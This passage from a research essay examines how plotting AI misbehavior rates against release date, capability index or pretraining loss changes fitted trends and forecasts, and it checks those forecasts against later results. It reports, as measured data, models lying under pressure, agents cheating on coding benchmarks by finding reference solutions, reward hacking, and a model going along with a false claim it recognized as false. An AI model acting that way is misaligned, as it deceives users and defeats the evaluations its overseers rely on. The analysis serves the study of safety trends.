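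σ_C² / (σ_C² + σ_e²)

Here σ_C is the standard deviation of the models' true capabilities, and σ_e is the standard error of the index. If σ_e is 1.5 points and σ_C is 8 points, the factor is 64/(64 + 2.25), or about 0.97, and the error hardly matters. If σ_C is only 2 points, the factor is 4/(4 + 2.25), or 0.64, and the plotted slope is more than a third smaller than the true slope.

Both cases are realistic. At 14 points a year, the scores of frontier models spread evenly over two years have a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with about 2 points over six months. If the true slope is −0.05 in log-odds per point, an analyst would typically estimate −0.048 from two years of models and −0.032 from six months. Someone comparing the two estimates might conclude that the relation between capability and misbehavior had weakened recently, even though only the range of models had changed.

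The standard error of the difference between two models' index scores can be larger than the difference itself. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are 2 points apart on AECI. If each score had an independent standard error of 1.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1. Dividing the difference in their audit scores by 2 points would then give a slope that looks precise but contains almost no information.

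An analyst who knows the standard error can divide the fitted slope by the attenuation factor. This also increases the slope's uncertainty, so it can't make up for a sample with too little spread. The correction assumes that errors in the index are unrelated to misbehavior, which fails if models gain points by cheating. It also requires a true standard error, whereas the error bars in Epoch AI's original paper show how far a score could move before the overall fit became 5% worse.

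Adding older and weaker models increases the spread in capability scores and so reduces the flattening of the slope. But those models also had different post-training, and if that affected their behavior, the slope will be steeper or shallower for reasons unrelated to capability.

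## How the same data give different slopes and forecasts on different axes

A slope per index point and a slope per year differ by one factor, the speed at which capability grows:

slope per year = slope per index point × index points per year

Suppose the log-odds of misbehavior fall by 0.03 for every point on a capability index. If the index grows by 8 points a year, roughly ECI's growth rate before April 2024, the log-odds fall by 0.24 a year. If it grows by 15 points a year, roughly ECI's rate after that date, they fall by 0.45 a year. Capability affects behavior in the same way in both cases, but after three years a misbehavior rate of 30% falls to 17% at the slower pace and to 10% at the faster one.

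The pace of capability gains also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company had one such speedup, which roughly doubled its pace. Even if misbehavior changed by the same amount per capability point at both companies, their trends plotted by date would bend about a year apart.

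The forecast also depends on which capability measure is used. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40%. A misbehavior trend of −0.24 a year would steepen to about −0.46 if misbehavior follows ECI, but only to about −0.34 if it follows the logarithm of the time horizon.

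The conversion is exact for two models, or for many models whose capability rises in a straight line with date. Real models scatter around that line, so dividing a yearly slope by the yearly gain in capability gives the wrong answer. Suppose the log-odds fall by exactly 0.45 a year, capability grows by 15 points a year, and date explains 80% of the variation in capability. Dividing gives a slope of −0.03 per point, but a line fitted directly to capability has a slope only 80% as steep, −0.024. An analyst who has the underlying data should refit the line on the new axis.

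### How a trend can change sign

Suppose now that capability makes behavior worse and safety work makes it better. Each point on the capability index adds 0.02 to the log-odds of misbehavior, and each year of safety work subtracts 0.5. If the index rises 15 points a year, the log-odds plotted against date fall by 0.20 a year (0.30 − 0.50). If the index rises 30 points a year, they rise by 0.10 a year (0.60 − 0.50). The two effects cancel at 25 points a year, so the trend against date is downward below that rate and upward above it.

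A doubling of the pace is plausible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites a recent trend of about 29 points a year from METR's graph of AECI. If the pace doubled, a forecaster who had seen only the slower years would get even the direction of the misbehavior trend wrong. But the example assumes that a year of safety work always achieves the same amount. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, the log-odds would fall by 0.40 a year.

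Plotting against capability can hide its harmful effect of 0.02 per point. If the plot contains one frontier model a year at the slower pace, the log-odds fall by 0.20 for every 15 points, or 0.013 per point. Capability appears to improve behavior because the more capable models also had more safety work.

The picture changes if the developer releases a small model alongside each large one:

| Model | Year | Index score | Log-odds of misbehavior | Misbehavior rate |
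|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, first generation | 0 | 130 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Small, first generation | 0 | 110 | −0.9 | 29% |
| Large, second generation | 1 | 145 | −0.7 | 33% |
| Small, second generation | 1 | 125 | −1.1 | 25% |

A line fitted to these four models by date falls by 0.20 a year, while one fitted by index score rises by 0.008 per point. The first line correctly describes how the average release is changing. The second has the right sign for the effect of capability but is much too shallow, because the stronger models are still newer on average. A fit that includes both date and index score recovers the true effects of 0.02 per point and −0.5 a year exactly, because these invented data have no noise.

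### Two Claude models on three axes

Real data show how far apart the forecasts can be. In the MASK tests of lying under pressure, Ren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lied in 33.4% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Anthropic released the two models on 20 June 2024 and 24 February 2025, 249 days (0.68 years) apart. 机器之心 gives their AECI scores as 130 and 140.5, and their pretraining loss as 0.279 for both.

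The lie rates correspond to log-odds of −0.690 and −1.015, so the change is −0.325. Dividing by the distance between the models on each axis gives the slope:

| Axis | Distance between the models | Slope in log-odds | Where the line reaches a 5% lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.68 years | −0.48 per year | March 2029 |
| AECI | 10.5 points | −0.031 per point | AECI of 203 |
| Pretraining loss | 0 | Undefined | Nowhere |

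A rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.944, which is 1.929 below the log-odds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At −0.477 a year, the line falls that far in 4.05 years and reaches 5% in March 2029. At −0.0309 per AECI point, it falls that far over 62.4 points and reaches 5% at an AECI of about 203. The two slopes are consistent with the conversion rule, since AECI grew by 15.4 points a year between the two models, and 15.4 × −0.031 is about −0.48.

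On the loss axis, the slope is undefined because the two models have the same published loss. More decimal places would help little. The published losses are rounded, so the true values could differ by up to 0.001. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss were 0.001 lower than the other model's, the line would reach 5% at a loss of about 0.273. If it were 0.001 higher, the line would reach 5% at about 0.285, which would absurdly imply that weaker pretraining makes models more honest.

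### From an index score to a year

Converting an AECI of 203 into a date requires an estimate of how fast AECI rises. Anthropic's best released model scored 169.9 in June 2026 (Fable 5) and 179.4 by November (Fable 5.2), a pace of about 23 points a year. At that pace, the remaining 23.5 points would take about a year, and a released model would reach 203 around the end of 2027.

That is more than a year earlier than the forecast by date, although both forecasts start from the same two lie rates. The whole difference comes from the pace of AECI growth. The forecast by date implicitly assumes that AECI keeps growing at 15.4 points a year, as it did between the two Sonnets. At that rate, Anthropic's best released model would have scored about 167 in November 2026, 12 points less than Fable 5.2 did.

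The converted forecast depends just as heavily on how fast AECI grows. AECI would reach 203 in about May 2028 if growth slowed to 15.4 points a year from November 2026, but in about September 2027 at the 29 points a year that dprkay cites.

AECI scores have risen even faster among Anthropic's unreleased models. According to 机器之心, the best internal model scored 175.8 in August 2026 and 186.3 in November. That 10.5-point rise matches the difference between the two Sonnets, but it took three months instead of eight. If lying depended only on AECI, its log-odds would fall by the same amount in both cases, but the slope against date would be about −1.3 a year for the internal models.

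The target also changes, because Anthropic refits AECI whenever it adds data. In its September system card, Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 159.46 and Mythos 5.1 at 161.98. In the December figures, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the same two models with stricter safeguards, score 169.9 and 174.6. The anchor, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed at 130. Anthropic said the shifts between refits were well within its error bars, but both December scores are above the 95% intervals it published in September.

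The refit also changed the apparent pace of growth. The two models came out about 12 weeks apart, so the September scores imply about 11 points a year and the December scores about 20. An analyst who took the target of 203 from one set of scores and the pace from the other could easily be wrong by a year or more, so the slope, target and pace should all come from the same fit.

### What two points can't show

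Two points can't establish a trend, because a straight line always fits them perfectly. That leaves no scatter from which to judge whether a line was a good choice or how uncertain its slope is.

Uncertainty in the lie rates alone makes both forecasts very imprecise. Each rate comes from 1,500 examples, so the 95% interval for the change of −0.325 is roughly −0.17 to −0.48. Over that range, the dated line reaches 5% at some point between late 2027 and the end of 2032, and the capability line reaches it at an AECI between about 183 and about 261.

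A stricter definition of lying moves the forecast even further. Ren and colleagues also ran each prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied in any run. On this count, the rate fell only from 44.7% to 42.1%. By the same calculation, it would reach 5% at an AECI of about 400, or in early 2042.

The forecast is also sensitive to the exact version of a model. Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, sometimes called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, with an AECI of 132.9. The full MASK results identify the tested model as the June version, so 130 is the right score. But many tables give only the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and an analyst could easily pick the wrong one:

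| Version assumed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Slope per year | Slope per AECI point | 5% by date | 5% by AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (AECI 130) | −0.48 | −0.031 | March 2029 | 203 |
| October 2024 (AECI 132.9) | −0.95 | −0.043 | March 2027 | 186 |

The wrong version brings the dated forecast forward by two years and lowers the target to a score that Anthropic's November internal model has already passed. For released models, the two axes now give nearly the same forecast. AECI grew at about 22 points a year between October 2024 and February 2025, close to its pace in late 2026, so Fable 5.2's successors would reach 186 in about February or March 2027. Forecasts on two axes agree when the pace in the fitted data matches the pace afterward, and their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

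Reasoning settings cause a similar problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AECI score comes from Anthropic's best internal configuration, which presumably includes extended reasoning, while its MASK rate appears to come from the standard mode, which doesn't. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 without reasoning, only 6.2 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With that gap, the line reaches 5% at an ECI of about 173.

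### How the forecasts fared

Later results from Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples collected in the same way as the public ones, allow a rough check. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the standard mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet both lied in about 27.7% of cases. A line through these two results is flat whether the horizontal axis is date or AECI, so it never reaches 5%.

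Yet Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, lied in only 4.7% of cases when it used extended reasoning. Both original forecasts had put a 5% rate years away, but Sonnet 4 got below it within three months of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. Sonnet 4's AECI can't have been anywhere near 203, since Fable 5 scored only 169.9 a year later.

Reasoning explains part of the drop, because turning it on reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate from 27.7% to 17.9%. The rest probably came from changes in training. Capability is a poor explanation, since Claude Opus 4, a larger model released on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4, lied in 12.1% of cases with reasoning on.

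The rate did not keep falling after that. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, gives results on the public examples. Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 both lied in 4.6% of cases. The newer Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 lied in 9.7% and 10.9%, and Mythos Preview lied in 4.6%. The original line by date predicts about 20% for Opus 4.5, more than four times the actual rate. The line by AECI predicts at least 13%, assuming Opus 4.5's AECI score was no higher than Fable 5's.

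In log-odds, the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 0.80, more than twice the difference between the two Sonnets. When a rate is already low, small changes in policy can shift the log-odds this much. Mythos 5.1, for instance, was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic traced this to cases where a developer instructed the model to make a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model recognized in its reasoning that the claim was false but went along with it, partly because it judged the response low-harm. A forecaster could not predict from capability or release date how a future model will treat such requests.

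### Stretching an axis and reordering it

Some changes of axis only move models closer together or farther apart. Anthropic's recent releases are an example, with loss and AECI figures from 机器之心:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A trend that is straight on AECI would bend sharply on loss, because the models come in the same order on both measures but are spaced differently. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, AECI rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by 0.002. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, AECI rose by 2 points while loss fell by 0.006. If the log-odds of misbehavior fell by 0.03 per AECI point, they would fall by 0.07 for each 0.001 drop in loss between the first pair of models and by 0.01 between the second.

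Stretching the horizontal axis, for example by taking the logarithm of training compute, preserves much of the information in a trend. If misbehavior falls from each model to the next on one axis, it also falls on the other. Spearman correlations stay the same size. An analyst who knows how the two scales correspond can convert the whole curve from one to the other and back.

Four OpenAI models show a change of axis that can't be converted in this way:

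| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the strongest model by loss, with o3 second, but o3 is the strongest by AECI, with GPT-4.5 third. In order of release, the models are GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning.

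No change of scale can turn these losses into the AECI scores. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, 0.904, but their AECI scores are 127 and 142.5, and a formula can't convert one loss into two scores. Even without GPT-4o, a formula that gives better losses higher scores would place GPT-4.5 above o3, although GPT-4.5 has the lower AECI score. Taking a logarithm, reversing the axis or stretching it in any other way would still leave GPT-4.5 at the far end of the loss scale. The losses don't reflect how much each model gained after pretraining.

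A perfect trend on one axis can disappear on another that orders the models differently. Suppose the log-odds of misbehavior fell by exactly 0.03 per AECI point. They would be 0.30 lower for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, 0.465 lower for o1 and 0.66 lower for o3. AECI would explain all of the variation among the four models, while loss would explain less than 1% of it, and the line fitted against loss would show slightly more misbehavior at better losses. Someone who saw only the loss plot would conclude that misbehavior is unrelated to how strong a model is.

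Reordering the models also changes the shape of real results. On the private MASK examples, Scale Labs found lie rates of 39.9% for GPT-4o, 40.7% for o1 and 43.1% for GPT-4.5. By release date, lying rises at every step. By AECI, it rises from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 and then falls for o1. The differences are within the margins of error, so neither pattern is good evidence of a trend. Even exact lie rates wouldn't make the two plots agree, because o1 comes before GPT-4.5 by release date and after it by AECI.

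The reordering also affects models other than these four. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses, so they appear close together on a plot against loss but further apart on a plot against date.

Before converting a trend from one axis to another, an analyst can plot the two axes against each other. If the points rise or fall steadily, the conversion will work, though a straight trend may become curved. If some points are out of order, the analyst should check whether measurement error could explain it. For example, Anthropic's internal model of August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 compared with 0.243) but also a lower AECI (175.8 compared with 177.4). That 1.6-point difference is small enough to be noise. The 12-point difference between GPT-4.5 and o3 is much harder to attribute to noise, and an analyst has to fit any misbehavior trend that includes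 both models separately on each axis.

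## Testing which axis predicts best

When two axes give different forecasts, an analyst can test them by fitting a trend on each axis to the older models and checking which better predicts the newest models' results. Pimpale and colleagues did this for capability benchmarks in 2025, comparing release date, training compute, Elo ratings and PC-1, a weighted sum of benchmark scores.

### Two comparisons with different winners

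The test used 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then predicted each group after the oldest from curves fitted only to the earlier groups.

In the first comparison, the forecaster knows the held-out model's position on the axis and predicts its benchmark scores. The errors are root mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.068 means a typical miss of about 7 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out of PC-1 because its score would otherwise help to predict itself.

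| Known about the held-out model | Error |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute (logarithm) | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The second comparison is closer to real forecasting. A model that doesn't exist yet has no PC-1 or Elo rating, so the forecaster has to start from its date or its compute. One can go from there directly to a benchmark score, or predict capability first and convert that into a score. Pimpale and colleagues measured these errors on frontier models only:

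| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Date was the worst predictor in the first comparison, but the best method in the second starts with date. Date predicts an arbitrary model's scores poorly because strong and weak models come out in the same month. Among frontier models, though, capability rises almost linearly with date, so date gives a quite accurate estimate of the next frontier model's PC-1, which can then be used to predict its scores. Compute works less well for this, probably because it doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms.

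The gain from the extra step must come from the data, because both routes fit the same family of curves. The direct route applies an S-curve to a straight line in date. The two-step route applies an S-curve to capability, which is itself a straight line in date. But the direct route uses just the handful of frontier models, while the two-step route needs those models only to link date to capability and can use every model to link capability to scores. This works if small and large models follow the same curve, which is a safer assumption for test scores than for behavior.

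The errors in the second table are noisy because there are so few frontier models, and some test windows were only two months long, so I wouldn't read much into the gap between 0.082 and 0.095. The advantage of capability measures over compute has some independent support. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) also found that principal components predicted stronger held-out models much more accurately than compute or model size did.

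### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three agent benchmarks, going from date to Elo to score because Elo ratings were public for nearly all frontier models. For January 2026 they predicted:

- 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with a simple setup, and 87% with the best available tools and prompts
- 55% and 66% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test
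- 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research where 1 matches the expert baseline

The forecasts are easiest to check on SWE-bench Verified, because developers routinely publish their scores. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast of 87% was somewhat too high. One possible reason is that the fitted curve levels off at 100%, which would be right only if every task were solvable and fairly graded. Checking the 54% forecast fairly would require the same simple setup, which capped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

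Pimpale and colleagues had warned of the opposite error, that progress might be faster than forecast, because almost all their data came from before reasoning models. This was a reasonable worry about predicting capability from date. Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, extended to August 2025, gives an ECI of about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month.

### The same test for misbehavior

An analyst can adapt the two-step forecast as follows:

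1. Pick a cutoff date and set aside every model released after it.
2. Among the older models, fit the log-odds of misbehavior to capability, with a separate starting level for each company.
3. Fit capability to release date, using only models that set a capability record when they came out.
4. Chain the two lines together and predict the models set aside.
5. Move the cutoff later and repeat.

In symbols, the chained forecast for date *t* is

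log-odds(*t*) = *a* + *b*(*c* + *d* × *t*)

where *a* is the company's starting level, *b* is the change in log-odds per index point, *c* is the capability level at date zero, and *d* is the number of index points gained per year.

The analyst should make each prediction twice, once with the held-out model's actual capability and once with the capability predicted from its date. If only the second is wrong, capability grew at an unexpected pace. If both are wrong, the relation between capability and behavior has probably changed.

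The separate starting levels matter because different companies' models misbehave at very different rates even when their capability is similar. *DecepEval* (2026) tested agents with and without an inducement to deceive, and found that Claude models deceived more under inducement than GPT models of similar coding ability. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.6% of the checks on undesirable behavior and GPT-6 Astra violated 19.2%, compared with 13.8% for the less capable Grok 4.7.

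Each kind of misbehavior also needs its own test. In *DecepEval*, more capable models generally deceived less when induced to do so in tool use, but slightly more in coding. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much corrective training Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed to reach a fixed safety target. The amount hardly changed with size for false answers, but grew roughly with the square root of size for risky stated dispositions. That growth was steeper among the larger models, so a fit to small models could underestimate how much training larger ones need.

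Tests should compare the chain with direct fits to date and compute, and with a forecast of no change, which is a stronger baseline than it looks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by having it answer real conversations from an earlier model's users. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from actual use. The no-change forecast was the previous model's rate in each category. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. Its largest error was on a form of reward hacking that was 21 times as common as predicted.

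A rate of zero has infinite log-odds, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count of misbehaviors and one to the total when they compare rates. A model that misbehaves in 0 of 96 cases then gets a rate of 0.5/97, or about 0.5%.

### When the chain fails

The chain assumes that models of equal capability behave alike regardless of when they are released, so its predictions fail if safety training improves in the meantime. Suppose the chain predicts a misbehavior rate of 20%, but a new training method lowers the log-odds of misbehavior by 1 at every level of capability. The actual rate will be about 8%.

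Predictions can also fail when improvement is steady, and in that case the extra data that helped Pimpale and colleagues can make them worse. The sign-reversal example has four invented models, a large and a small one in each of two years. When fitted to capability alone, their log-odds of misbehavior rise by 0.008 per index point. Capability grows by 15 points a year, so the chain predicts that the log-odds will rise by 0.12 a year, but they actually fall by 0.20. For the next large model, at 160 points, the chain predicts a misbehavior rate of 37%, while the true rate is 29%. Including the small models makes the fitted line reflect more of capability's harmful effect, and the chain has no term for the safety work that outweighs that effect.

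A recent reversal in cheating would have defeated most trend forecasts. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, checked whether agents that passed coding tasks had earned the pass or had, for example, found the reference solution in the project's version history. The share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating went up and then down:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
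|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

A line fitted to each developer's first two models slopes upward against both date and capability, so on either axis it predicts more cheating from the newest model. A forecast of no change would also have been badly wrong, but less so. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but that explains only a little of the drop in cheating. On the 36 tasks both models passed, the cheating rate was 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Better training at nearly the same capability would explain this, but Luo and colleagues did not standardize the agents' access to the network or version history, so the cause is uncertain.

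### What researchers have tested so far

No published study seems to compare these axes by how well they predict misbehavior in held-out models. The closest, *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), tested 60 models under repeated pressure from a user, for instance to agree that 5 × 9 is 54 or to write a false doctor's note. Newer and more capable models gave in less often. The rate of giving in had a rank correlation of −0.64 with ECI and −0.67 with release date.

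But ECI and date had a correlation of 0.92, so the two results are largely the same. Holding date fixed reduced the correlation with ECI to −0.23, and holding ECI fixed reduced the correlation with date to −0.10. Neither reduced correlation was statistically significant, and Parikh concludes that the data can't separate the two explanations.

*EvilGenie* (2025) also plots reward hacking in programming tasks against both release date and the share of problems solved. It found no significant overall trend over time, though among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer models and those that solved more problems cheated less. This analysis, too, covers only models already tested, without predicting how new ones would behave.

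### Putting date and capability in one regression

The natural repair for the chain is to add date to the behavior equation:

log-odds of misbehavior = *a*(company) + *b* × capability + *g* × date

Here *b* is the effect of one more index point among models released at the same time, and *g* is the effect of one more year among equally capable models. A forecaster can put both the predicted capability and the date into the equation. The forecast now accounts for safety work, but it still depends on that work continuing at its past pace.

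Estimating *b* and *g* separately is hard because frontier models are nearly always both newer and more capable than their predecessors. Suppose capability has always grown by 15 points a year and the log-odds of misbehavior have fallen by 0.45 a year. Capability might account for the whole decline, with *b* = −0.03 and *g* = 0. Or rising capability might increase misbehavior while safety work reduces it by more, with *b* = +0.05 and *g* = −1.2. Both explanations fit the past equally well. If capability growth doubles to 30 points a year, the first predicts that the log-odds will fall by 0.90 a year, and the second predicts that they will rise by 0.30.

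Real data are not quite that bad, because capability scatters a little around its trend. The overlap with date multiplies the standard error of *b* by

1 / √(1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of the variation in capability that date explains. If date explains 94% of the variation in frontier ECI, the factor is 1/√0.06, or about 4. Making up for that with more data would take about 17 times as many models.

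A wider choice of models often helps separate capability from release date, though not always by much. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two across 757 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that date explained only 50.5% of the variation in a general capability factor across 96 model configurations. The shares of variation given below for Parikh and *The Price of Intelligence* are approximate because they are squared rank correlations. Those for the two Epoch AI samples come from straight-line fits to Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

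| Models | Variation in capability explained by date | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 13 record-setting reasoning models (Epoch AI) | 98% | 7 |
| 54 models with both values (Parikh) | 85% | 2.6 |
| 757 models (*The Price of Intelligence*) | 77% | 2.1 |
| 32 OpenAI models since September 2024 (Epoch AI) | 67% | 1.7 |
| 96 model configurations (Zhu) | 50.5% | 1.4 |

Overlap between predictors harms forecasts less than it harms explanations. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts misalignment from training data, uses two predictors with a correlation of 0.97. One of them received a negative weight, which taken literally would mean that training data aimed more consistently at a failure makes that failure less likely. Dropping that predictor left the forecasts as good as before or slightly better, so the negative weight was not evidence of such an effect. An analyst can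 likewise forecast even when *b* and *g* are poorly determined, as long as capability and date keep moving together at the same rate as before.

### Why small, late models help

A small model released late is new but not especially capable, a combination that frontier models lack. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, released in March 2026, has an ECI of 146.3, almost the same as the 146.4 of o4-mini, which was released 11 months earlier. If GPT-5.4 Nano misbehaves less than o4-mini, higher general capability can't be the reason. The full GPT-5.4 came out the same month as Nano and scores 156.5, so comparing those two shows the effect of capability with release date almost fixed.

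Suppose the log-odds of misbehavior scatter by 0.5 around the regression. With the 13 record-setting models, the standard error of *b* is about 0.13 per index point, far too large to detect an effect of 0.03. With OpenAI's 32 models, it falls to about 0.017, because there are more models and their capability and date are less correlated.

The few matched pairs with published results suggest that behavior changes at fixed capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 are about one ECI point apart, but in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Haiku 4.5, the newer model, did better on 7 of 8 measures of problems such as bias and sycophancy. Haiku 4.5 also has the same ECI as Claude Opus 4 (143.0) but lied less than half as often on MASK. However, the two MASK rates come from different sets of examples. If these pairs are typical, a chain without a date term will overestimate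 misbehavior in new models.

Developers may train small models to imitate larger ones or give them less safety training. Any resulting difference in misbehavior would then look like an effect of capability in the regression. An analyst should check whether *b* changes much when the smallest models are left out.

### What a report should state

A misbehavior trend is much easier to judge if the report includes four things:

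- **The axis chosen before the analyst saw the data.** With five or six axes available, one of them may show a trend by luck. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance and reported the two that failed. For forecasts, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) recorded 11 predictions about unreleased models, including a range of 9 to 10 for Claude Opus 4.8 on one safety score.
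- **The results on the other axes.** *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) recalculated its 15 correlations with capability on six other measures, including ECI, Elo and release date, and 14 kept their sign on all six. *Propensity Inference* (2026) first grouped models by METR time horizon and then checked ECI, finding no strong trend on either. For a forecast, the report should give the held-out error on each axis.
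- **The source and version of every axis value.** Epoch AI gives the day it accessed its ECI data and offers the exact file for download. The report should also name the model version and reasoning setting behind each value.
- **The models left out, and why.** Adding 19 models weakened the correlation between capability and misbehavior in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Parikh's second round of tests dropped six models that would not run and added four others, and the published files record the reason for each change.

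## Where superhuman systems lie on each axis

To forecast how superhuman systems will behave, an analyst has to estimate where they lie on the horizontal axis. No axis has an established point for them, and on some axes nobody can give even a rough range.

### Release date

A plot against release date also requires a forecast of when superhuman systems will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

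Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher, and each date gives a different misbehavior rate. Suppose the rate is 20% in December 2026 and its log-odds fall by 0.45 a year:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Misbehavior rate on that date |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match the current speed of progress | February 2027 | 19% |
| Extending the trend in models' skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | 15–16% |
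| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | 14% |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | 11% |

The earliest date gives the highest rate because it leaves the least time for safety work. Someone who expects no such system until mid-2035 would read about 0.5% off the same line. So the people most skeptical of fast AI progress get the lowest rate, as long as they trust the line to hold for another eight and a half years.

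The four methods are less independent than they look. The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

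The forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most had been too slow. This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't show that the newest, much faster forecasts are also too slow.

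### Compute and loss

Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 estimates of the training compute needed for a human-level system, which are based on biology, range from about 10²⁴ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The lowest is roughly the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest is roughly what all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not superhuman, used 38 times the lowest estimate, but more than 15 orders of magnitude remain between its training compute and the highest estimate. If the log-odds of misbehavior fell by 0.3 per tenfold increase in compute, a rate of 20% at the bottom of that remaining range would fall to about 0.2% at the top.

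The compute needed for a superhuman system also falls as algorithms improve. Suppose it would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's algorithms. In two years, the same system would take about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP if algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, or 3 × 10²⁶ if they improve sixfold a year.

The target for superhuman systems stays fixed on an effective compute axis, because effective compute is measured in units of one fixed recipe, but the target has to be estimated separately. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that their model originally based it on METR's time horizons. They chose a horizon that would mean full automation of coding and estimated how much effective compute a model would need to reach it. A target set this way is subject to all the doubts about time horizons, plus those about the conversion to effective compute.

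The loss axis doesn't even have an agreed range for superhuman systems. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss, but nobody knows how much. A model could also become superhuman well before reaching that minimum. Human performance isn't a useful reference point either. In experiments that Buck Shlegeris and colleagues published in 2022, people predicted the next token worse than even small language models did, so models passed human level on this axis years ago, long before anyone would have called them superhuman. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's own scale, but there is no known equivalent on Anthropic's.

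### ECI

Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, fix the ECI scale, and no point on it is defined by human performance. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a trade-off in which the index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside measure, but its scores are harder to interpret.

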